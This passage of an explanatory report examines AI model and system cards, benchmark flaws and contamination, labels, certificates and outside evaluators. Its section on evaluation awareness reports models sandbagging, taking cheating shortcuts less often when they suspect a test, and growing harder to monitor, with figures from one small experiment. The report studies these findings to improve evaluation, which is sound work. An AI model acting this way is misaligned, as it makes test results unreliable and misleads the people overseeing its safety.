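This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked most, had the lowest score in every version of the game. In the versions where the teammate made mistakes, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. So much caution would do far less harm in a payment system that can safely wait for confirmation. Chen's sample was also small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

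## Model cards, system cards and benchmark claims

An agent that picks its helpers by model name relies on what people believe about that model, and much of that belief comes from documents the model's developer wrote. A model card describes a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. A system card is the longer version that AI labs publish with major releases. Many of the test results are benchmark scores, such as the share of a standard set of tasks that the model completed correctly.

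Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format after researchers found that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Those errors had come to light only once the systems were in use. The proposed card was one or two pages long and had nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors that might affect performance, such as lighting or a person's age
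- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- results broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One describes a program that detects smiles. It shows that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling more often than it does people in other groups, and it warns against using the program to judge emotions. Anyone can repeat the test because the photographs are public. The other card covers a program that detects toxic comments. Its training data belong to the developer, so outsiders have to take the card's description of them on trust.

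Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and also recommended outside audits.

### A system card, line by line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared in September 2026, two months before the next versions. Both are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The table lists statements from the card's summary and who can check them.

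| Statement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch | Customers who kept a record of what Fable 5 blocked |
| Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests reported | Vetted users, if they can also get the tests |
| Anthropic has found no critical jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1 | Anyone can look for one, but only Anthropic knows how hard it looked |
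| Fable and Mythos are the same model | Anthropic |
| Mythos could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace a rare expert | Anthropic and the testers it admits |
| The model is well below Anthropic's own researchers in ability | Anthropic, with partial evidence from an outside evaluator |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour is low | Nobody directly, because it is a forecast |

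Most of the statements that matter for safety are in the lower half of the table. The claim that Mythos could not replace a rare expert may be wrong if the model sandbagged, meaning that it failed a test on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges "some uncertainty" about this judgment and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

The risk grades are also hard to compare. The September card presents "low" as an increase from "very low", but Anthropic had already called alignment risk low in its June card for the previous models.

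An outside evaluator named in a card may have examined only some of the card's claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote a summary for the card of the next version, Mythos 5.2. METR reports that it worked unpaid and drafted the text, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final wording. The summary covers the model's ability to do AI research, based on access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. METR's involvement is therefore some reason to trust the card's account of research ability, but no reason to put more trust in its cybersecurity scores.

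### How complete the documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores AI developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The team added new indicators, made several old ones harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

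Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that submitted their own reports. The index team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that writes its own report can disclose new information in it, so part of a gap between two companies' scores may reflect willingness to submit a report.

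The index measures openness, not accuracy. A company that publishes a wrong figure for its training data has still disclosed more than one that publishes nothing. The models in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are also several generations old.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what developers report after releasing a model and found uneven progress among 13 organisations. Its researchers read more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), looking for information such as usage data and incident reports. Partnership on AI is concerned that, under voluntary commitments and new laws, developers increasingly give this information to officials privately. A regulator may then know a good deal about a model while its public model card contains little information.

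The big labs publish longer cards than most developers do. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out the ones on evaluation and limitations, which a buyer needs most.

### Claims that someone else can test

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by researchers from universities, companies and think tanks, proposed a way to rely less on the card writer's integrity. It argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. "This translation service deletes every document within a day" is verifiable if someone can inspect the service, but "We take safety seriously" is not. The paper compared AI with aviation,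 where passengers rely on inspections, laws and engineering norms much more than on an airline's publicity.

Its ten recommendations fall under three headings.

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Outside audits, deliberate attempts to break one's own systems, rewards for people who report flaws, shared reports of incidents |
| Software | Audit trails, research on how models reach their outputs, training methods that protect privacy |
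| Hardware | Security features in AI chips, precise measurement of computing power, computing power for academics |

Some means of verification now exist. Anthropic lets outside testers examine its models before release, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing. Developers can sign model files with free tools, and some AI chips can produce signed evidence of the software they are running. Partnership on AI still has to track some practices, including incident reporting, company by company.

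Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Anthropic's forecast of catastrophic risk is one of these, although a developer can still publish the evidence behind such a forecast.

### Signatures, badges, reruns and attestations

Suppose a clinic wants to download a free model to summarise patients' letters, and the model's card lists a score of 92% on a medical exam. Several technical checks could support parts of that card.

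A signature protects model files much as it protects an agent card. The publisher signs a list of short fingerprints, one computed from each file, and the clinic recomputes them to check whether any file has changed. The signature covers the model card only if the card's fingerprint is on the list. A signed card also prevents the publisher from later denying that it claimed 92%. That may make the publisher more careful, but it does not make the figure true.

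A verified-organisation badge shows that the repository has confirmed who holds the account, perhaps by checking a company email domain. This helps users avoid lookalike accounts. The badge appears beside everything the organisation uploads, including abandoned experiments.

If another laboratory reruns the exam and also gets 92%, the publisher probably didn't invent or mistype the figure. But a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model, as reruns of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, have shown. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In February 2026 Epoch improved its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), its test environment and its limits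 on how much text a model may process, and the same models scored significantly higher. A clinic with a poor set-up may therefore get worse results than those on the model card, even if the card is accurate.

Benchmark scores also vary by chance. If a model solves 80% of such problems in the long run, its score on a random 500 of them will usually fall between 76.5% and 83.5%. A lead of one or two points on a benchmark of this size is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

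Attestation can help check whether the model behind a web address is the one named in the card, which a rerun leaves uncertain. A secure chip can measure the software and model it has loaded and sign that measurement together with the output. A cryptographic proof can also show that a model with a certain fingerprint produced the output, without revealing the model. Such proofs take far more computation than running the model, which limits their use for large models.

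With all of these in place, the clinic would know which organisation published the model and that that same model scored 92%. It would still not know whether the model had seen the exam questions in training, or how well an exam score predicts skill at summarising letters.

### The Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rated model was what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, and was different from the model people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

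The LMArena votes were real, and Meta had disclosed in small print that the tested model differed from the one available for download. But readers applied the rating to the downloadable version, which had nearly the same name. This mistake is technically easy to prevent. If a leaderboard publishes the fingerprint of the model it tested, anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of the download. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, an attestation can serve the same purpose. LMArena responded by changing its policies.

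Ranks can make such a gap look larger than it is. On this kind of scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of votes equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and many models may fit between two ratings that far apart.

Even when the fingerprint matches, a published rating can be too high because the lab picked the best of several results. Suppose a lab privately enters 20 equally good versions of a model, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 20 ratings will be about 19 points above that version's true level, purely by luck. If the lab publishes only that rating and releases exactly that version, every check will still pass. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many versions the lab tried.

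Even a fair rating measures what visitors prefer, and they may vote for a wrong answer because it is friendly and confident. A test with known answers is more useful to a buyer who needs accuracy.

### A benchmark that people had checked

Tests with known answers have their own faults, and SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove them. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the fix works.

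OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the benchmark as a "human-validated subset" of SWE-bench. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. "Verified" in the name referred to those two properties at that time.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

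| Fault | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for something the problem never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail the tests.

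The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which o3, a strong model, often failed. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the audit had little chance of finding tests so lax that they accept wrong answers.

The other fault was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material during training. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

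Unfair tests lower scores by rejecting good work, while memory raises them by letting a model pass tests it otherwise could not. If the 82 faulty problems could be solved only through memory or luck, the highest possible score without either would be 83.6%, and the best published score had just reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but in its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which later software release had introduced the setting that the tests required.

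A reader can't correct a score for contamination, because the size of the error differs from model to model. Two models that score 80% may rely on different mixtures of skill and memory, and signing, rerunning or attesting the scores would not show how much of each was involved. OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it discounted, but it also listed its own model as contaminated and published examples that others can check.

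OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination, but still some. OpenAI also favours problems that experts write privately. Keeping the problems private keeps the answers out of training data but makes scores harder for outsiders to reproduce.

### A model that suspects a test

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen before. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The figure comes from AISI's work on how easily people can monitor AI systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI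 had expected.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if a model does so, even constant suspicion won't distort the results. The important thing to measure is therefore how much suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 contains very little information about this effect.

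For a related figure in the card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored how much the idea of being tested had shaped a real choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. In one of the two conditions, peralice used the first sentence of the instructions to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

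| Model | Took the shortcut, no mention of a benchmark | Took the shortcut, benchmark mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single task, on which the models were known to cheat, and the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, roughly a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so it may well be the more honest model overall.

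The numbers still show how a test result can go wrong. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is being tested. The test then measures

*s* × (cheating rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (cheating rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it is convinced it is being tested and in 34% when it is not. If it is convinced in 43% of test runs, its measured cheating rate would be 22%. If it is convinced in 96%, the measured rate would be 8%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its true rate there is 34%, so the 8% figure is 26 percentage points too low. This calculation combines figures from separate experiments, and a model that also suspects tests during ordinary work would cheat less than 34% of the time there. But to know how far to adjust its result, the developer needs both cheating rates as well as the share of runs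 in which the model suspects a test.

A model that identifies a prompt as a likely test might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when the test measures dangerous skills. Both distortions make a model look safer than it is. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and sandbagging in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

More realistic tests are one remedy. AISI built software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models there considered whether they were being tested much less often than in the open-source tool it was based on. That is encouraging, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, is a more direct check, and a developer could report both rates in its card. AISI's *How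 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also gives a practical reason to keep watching agents after release. Recent incidents, one of them during AISI's own testing, have shown agents behaving in ways their developers did not intend.

### Whether cards change what readers believe

The 32,000-card study offers some evidence that readers respond to documentation. It added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate effect on downloads. Research on freelance platforms similarly found that a badge raised orders. But downloads are free, and the effect may reflect convenience, since a good card explains how to run the model. It does not show that anyone came to believe the model was safer or more accurate, let alone that they believed it too strongly.

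To measure trust inflation, researchers could show programmers a model card reporting 80% on SWE-bench Verified and ask what share of the bugs in their own company's software the model would fix. A second group would answer the same question after seeing the card without the score. The researchers would then run the model on those bugs and compare the share it fixes with the estimates. A third group could see the score and also read OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, to test whether knowing a benchmark's faults makes estimates more accurate or only lowers them.

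Expert readers can be sceptical of system cards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on them, headed one part of Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Such readers are a poor guide to how a busy purchasing manager reads a card, but their criticism can give developers a reason not to measure or disclose problems. Critics could fault Anthropic over evaluation awareness because Anthropic had measured it and published the 43% figure, which they would not have had if the company had never tested for it.

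Someone comparing two cards may therefore trust the wrong one, because a card that lists no limitations can look better than one that lists ten. Similarly, headlines without warnings looked more accurate to people who had seen warnings on others. On a repository where most developers leave the limitations section empty, a reader can learn almost nothing about a model from an empty section.

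## Safety certificates, labels and outside audits of AI systems

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on a developer's own model card can look for an outside check, which may take the form of a certificate, an auditor's report or a mark on the product.

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI system that ranks job applicants. The seller has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, plans to put the European CE mark on the product, and built it on a model that an outside evaluator has tested. The bank mainly wants to know whether the system will reject good candidates because of their age or sex.

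| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | EU conformity assessment | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | How a company manages its AI work | Controls that protect a service and its data | Whether a high-risk system meets legal requirements | The abilities or risks of a particular model |
| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm | Often the seller, sometimes an approved outside body | A nonprofit, a company or a government institute |
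| Who pays | The certified company | The audited company | The seller | Donors, the developer or taxpayers |
| What outsiders can read | The certificate and its scope | Usually nothing without a confidentiality agreement | A declaration and, for many systems, a database entry | A report, or a summary in the system card, sometimes with cuts |
| When it lapses | After three years, with yearly checks in between | No expiry date, but buyers usually want a report from the past year | When the seller substantially changes the system, or after four or five years for an outside body's certificate | No fixed date, but new model versions overtake it |
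| Likely misreading | The company's AI is safe | The AI gives correct answers | A public authority tested the system | The evaluator approved the model's release |

### Certificates for the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its work. Certification bodies issue the certificates, rather than the standards bodies that wrote it. A certification body reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the company follows them. It asks, for example, who is responsible for AI risks and whether the company has assessed how its systems affect people.

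The certifier could therefore confirm that the seller has a procedure for detecting age bias without measuring how many older applicants the system rejects. If the procedure tolerates a large gap between age groups, the seller can follow it perfectly and still sell a biased system. The certificate may be some evidence of fairness, because companies with working procedures probably find more of their own faults. But it may cover only one department, so the bank should read the scope statement before counting the certificate as evidence.

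SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession and concerns the controls around a service, such as who can log in and how the company handles a data breach. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its data processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

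Auditors usually test samples, so they can miss occasional failures. If 2% of changes to access rights lacked a manager's approval, an auditor who examined 25 random changes would have about a 60% chance of finding no fault. Even from a perfect report, the bank would learn only that applicants' data is fairly secure, and nothing about how the system ranks them.

Buyers have long had trouble telling seals and certificates apart. WIK's *Trust in data processing*, a German study of IT security, identified 49 that might matter to small and medium-sized businesses. It notes that a seal verifies that a company met the criteria on a specific date, and that buyers often have to do their own research to tell whether a seal meets their needs.

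### The European mark

The EU's AI Act addresses the bank's concern more directly. It classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk and requires their makers to examine the training data for bias, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Before selling such a system, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements, and then add the CE mark.

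For recruitment and most other high-risk uses, the maker does the assessment itself. Government-approved outside organisations, called notified bodies, take part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The bank would therefore have an ISO certificate from an outsider who had not tested the product and a CE mark based on the seller's own assessment. Someone who saw both might easily assume that an outsider had tested the product.

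A self-assessment still has some value because the maker signs a declaration that makes it legally responsible, and the authorities can demand its technical documents and fine it. But a buyer can't see those documents and has to rely on the authorities to check them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A seller who calls a recruitment tool compliant today is describing preparations for these duties. A device that contains AI may already have a CE mark under an older law, such as one on electrical safety.

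### When the check itself fails

The French company PIP sold breast implants with the CE mark after the German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Patients who thought the mark meant that an outsider had tested the silicone were mistaken. The EU has since required notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers of the medical devices they oversee, including devices that contain AI.

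Delve is an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer on Substack accused it of giving customers fabricated evidence and of drafting conclusions that auditors then approved with little scrutiny. Delve called the post misleading and said that it only automates the paperwork, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that, like its competitors, it offers customers templates for documenting their procedures.

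Templates are normal in this business, and a prepared text can be accurate, but the auditor still has to compare it with what the company actually does. In its reply, Delve said who signed the reports, but a signature can't show how carefully the signer checked them. If the allegations are true, even a buyer who knew what SOC 2 covers would have trusted the reports too much, just as careful website visitors trusted TRUSTe's seal too much when it had missed annual reviews. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the auditor which records it sampled and what exceptions it found.

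### How people react to labels on AI

A flawed label misleads only the people who take notice of it, and several experiments suggest that the public takes little notice of labels on AI. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, although people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the system more. Participants wanted mathematical verification the most, even though they understood seals for it the least.

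This kind of verification, known as formal verification, is a proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give an example for a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money:

for every client *x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

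Here *f*(*x*) is the portfolio that the program recommends, and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". A proof guarantees that no client who reports being cautious will get a portfolio that the program's makers define as risky, but not that the portfolio will make money or that the makers' definition of risk is good.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much to give an adviser to invest. Each participant read a description of one of four advisers. The descriptions included the limits of each check, such as the fact that certification did not ensure that the robo-adviser worked correctly.

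| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser with a formal proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human with a certificate | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and investment did not differ significantly among the three robo-advisers. Tausch and colleagues point to the €15,000 gap between the median investments and suggest that a proof might influence behaviour without people noticing. But many participants chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median could have shifted a lot if a few people had chosen differently. The average investments with a proof and with no check differed by only €4,346. Given how much individual answers varied, the true gap could plausibly be anything from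 about −€3,000 to €12,000, so the experiment doesn't establish that the proof affected investment.

The proof made people feel that they understood the robo-adviser better (3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 without any check). The researchers did not test whether these people's understanding had improved. If it had not, the proof gave them false confidence in their own judgment, which questions about trust in the adviser would not measure.

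Participants reacted much more strongly to the adviser's results. Half of them then read that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. A random member of the first group would trust the adviser more than a random member of the second about 81% of the time. The text attributed these returns to both the market and the investment strategy, so they were only partial evidence about the adviser. Participants may have relied too much on one lucky or unlucky period and too little on the proof.

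Labeling an AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had little effect in an experiment with 478 people. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described software that helped with route planning, parking and steering. The two groups held the AI about equally responsible and were equally confident about using it. They differed on only two of eight further questions about accepting the technology, with the "trustworthy" group rating the AI as easier to use and more benevolent.

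The researchers had expected the word "trustworthy" to lower ratings of benevolence, so this result needs confirmation. If there were no real effects on eight independent questions, at least one would still appear significant about a third of the time, and two or more about 6% of the time. Every participant saw one of the two labels, so the experiment can't show whether either word increases trust compared with no label.

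Warnings can change people's opinions of an AI system without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used an AI that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that it was an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its possible effects slightly reduced people's trust in the AI, but had a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. The largest change was in ratings of the AI's moral trustworthiness. A random person who saw a label would rate it lower than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

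*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which labels did increase trust in AI. The findings may differ because a label raises trust most when people are undecided, and adds little when they already trust or distrust a system strongly. Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom work with AI, about labels similar to the energy ratings on household appliances. One interviewee called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer seemed.

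These experiments, like those on check marks, did not measure trust inflation. People who reacted little to the labels may still have misunderstood them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which a web seal for business and security practices instead raised shoppers' expectations of product quality. Most participants in the label experiments were members of the public, whereas ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports are mainly for corporate buyers, who may require them before signing a contract. In contrast to people's muted reactions, small language models gave up correct answers more often when a wrong majority held a safety credential.

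### A label that outlives its check

A label can be accurate and useful at first, then mislead people because nobody maintains the check behind it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied an economics course at a British university where a lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides. A teaching assistant checked everything against the course material and corrected weak drafts before the materials went to students with the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

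Only the second half of the course had these materials. The average mark for that half rose from 34.1 out of 50 the previous year to 34.9, while the average for the first half fell from 35.9 to 34.3. Dang and Nguyen estimate the benefit as the difference between these changes, 2.3 marks. The clearest gain was among weaker students. The number scoring below 30 in the second half fell from 20 to 9 out of 85, while in the first half it rose from 6 to 16.

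The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the checking. The podcasts and quizzes might have helped even if nobody had verified them, and students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second. A better test would give two groups the same materials and check them for only one group.

In interviews and written feedback, 36 students described how they had used the materials. Several relaxed when they saw the label, mainly because they knew the person behind it. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another said the label had made him more critical, because he could stop looking for basic errors and ask deeper questions. The label therefore did not make every student less critical, but the researchers worked from notes of informal conversations and can't say how common each reaction was.

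Dang and Nguyen warn that people can keep trusting a label after the checking has become careless. Producing and checking a week's course materials took about half an hour, most of it spent on checking. If the university asked the person doing this work to cover ten courses in the same time, each set would get three minutes, but the label would look the same. A new version of the AI could also make kinds of mistakes that the checker has not learned to look for. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what, and when.

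### Evaluators inside the AI companies

For evaluations of the most advanced AI models, a record of this kind also has to specify what the evaluator could see. Companies used to give outside testers limited access for a short time. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI wrote that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. OpenAI reported the testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It has also said that outside teams use their own methods to examine particular risks, including deception and cyberattacks for GPT-5.

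The nonprofit evaluator METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR warned that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". It also expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, so treating its scores as an upper limit on their abilities would have been too reassuring.

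In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees much closer access, with workspace and equipment at the company and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these employees to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

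METR has less power than the bank examiners it is compared to, who work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish what it finds or end the arrangement. Access also doesn't guarantee good work. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face has a stake in the subject because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

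OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, so having four assessors doesn't mean that each has examined everything or that together they have covered every serious risk.

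### Who pays and who approves the report

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It relies on donations and says it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Even without a fee, METR could be reluctant to offend the companies because it needs their cooperation for much of its work. It has, however, evaluated some models without their developers' involvement.

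Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's staff will try to break Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

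A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people who run its evaluation team may depend on the contract, and a harsh report could strain a valuable business relationship. As with TRUSTe and BBBOnline, payment alone doesn't determine how strict a check is, but when a company pays its evaluator, it is worth knowing who can end the contract and who decides what the evaluator publishes.

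Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Two reports on the same company may therefore both be labeled "independent" even if the company could have blocked only one of them.

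Letting a company block evaluators' reports can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company can read all five reports and publish only a favourable one, it has a 67% chance of getting a clean report. If it must choose one evaluator in advance and publish that evaluator's report regardless of the result, the chance is 20%. A reader who sees one clean report therefore needs to know how many others the company commissioned.

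### What METR's reports leave open

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

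Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they do with a certificate whose audit report is private. METR reduces the risk of misreading by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Without this information, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete or that the hidden evidence was conclusive.

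A negative review can also be misread. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. This finding is about the argument and does not mean that the risk was high. METR later updated its review because Anthropic planned changes to the report. Quoting only the original review or only the update could misrepresent what METR found.

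Some reviews also extend to models that didn't exist at the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic claimed that its assessment also applied to future models within stated limits. This avoids a new report after every small change, but someone has to check whether each new model falls within the limits. Even an evaluator with full access can't rule out that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

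### Audits by deadline

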